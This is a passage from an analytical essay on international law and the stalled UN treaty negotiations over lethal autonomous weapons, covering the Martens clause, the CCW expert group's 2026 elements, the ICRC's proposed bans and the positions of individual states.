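Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. On a narrow reading, it only restates that customary law still binds states where treaties don't cover an issue. On a broad reading, a weapon can be illegal simply because it offends humanity or the public conscience. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective response to rapid changes in military technology, but the judges could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. The clause is therefore unlikely to settle the argument about autonomous weapons by itself.

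It is also hard to establish what the public conscience demands. In an Ipsos poll published in 2021, 61% of people across 28 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz found in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) that Americans became more willing to use them if doing so would protect American troops. Simpson and Müller expect the aversion to fade, just as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines.

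### The treaty talks

States have mainly discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At the 2021 review conference, a majority wanted to negotiate binding rules, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

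The convention's group of governmental experts then spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding, and adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' meeting transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records a summary by the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The elements define the weapons, confirm that the laws of war apply to them, and require control and human judgment to ensure that attacks are legal. They also cover measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and responsibility for its use.

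The definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its makers designed it for, as the chair explained at the 4 September session, according to the United Nations transcript. It includes weapons that pick their own targets within a category, as the Harpy does with radars. A weapon that attacks a particular formation its users have identified does not meet the definition on that basis alone.

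The wording on human control leaves states a lot of freedom. Italy's delegate said people could exercise control directly or indirectly. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, indirect control could be enough.

Supporters of a treaty had wanted the agreement to go further. The day before it was reached, the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript that some states thought "shall" sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria later complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations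 and of practical guidance on exercising control.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two rules that would go beyond existing law. The first would ban the development and use of autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The second would restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus carrying troops would not qualify, because the soldiers might get off before the weapon struck.

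The ICRC's reasons in that paper are largely practical. It finds it hard to imagine weapons that target people being used in realistic combat without a significant risk of illegal attacks, including on the wounded and those who surrender. It also fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would obtain them. A consequentialist could accept all of these reasons. The ban would cover the machine in Cases A, C and D. In Case B, it would forbid a weapon that searched for the mortar crew but might allow one that searched for the mortar, although both would kill the same four men.

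The review conference in November 2026 gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

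About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had formally proposed negotiations. A month earlier, 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single country has a veto.

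Russia had told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that these weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States asked for several more years to work out how existing law applies, and for states to share their current practices voluntarily. Both positions allow human control but would let each government decide how much is enough.

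Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them elsewhere, and India objected to parallel sets of rules. A separate treaty could include the Red Cross's ban without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and five European countries that border Russia have recently left it because they want mines for defence.
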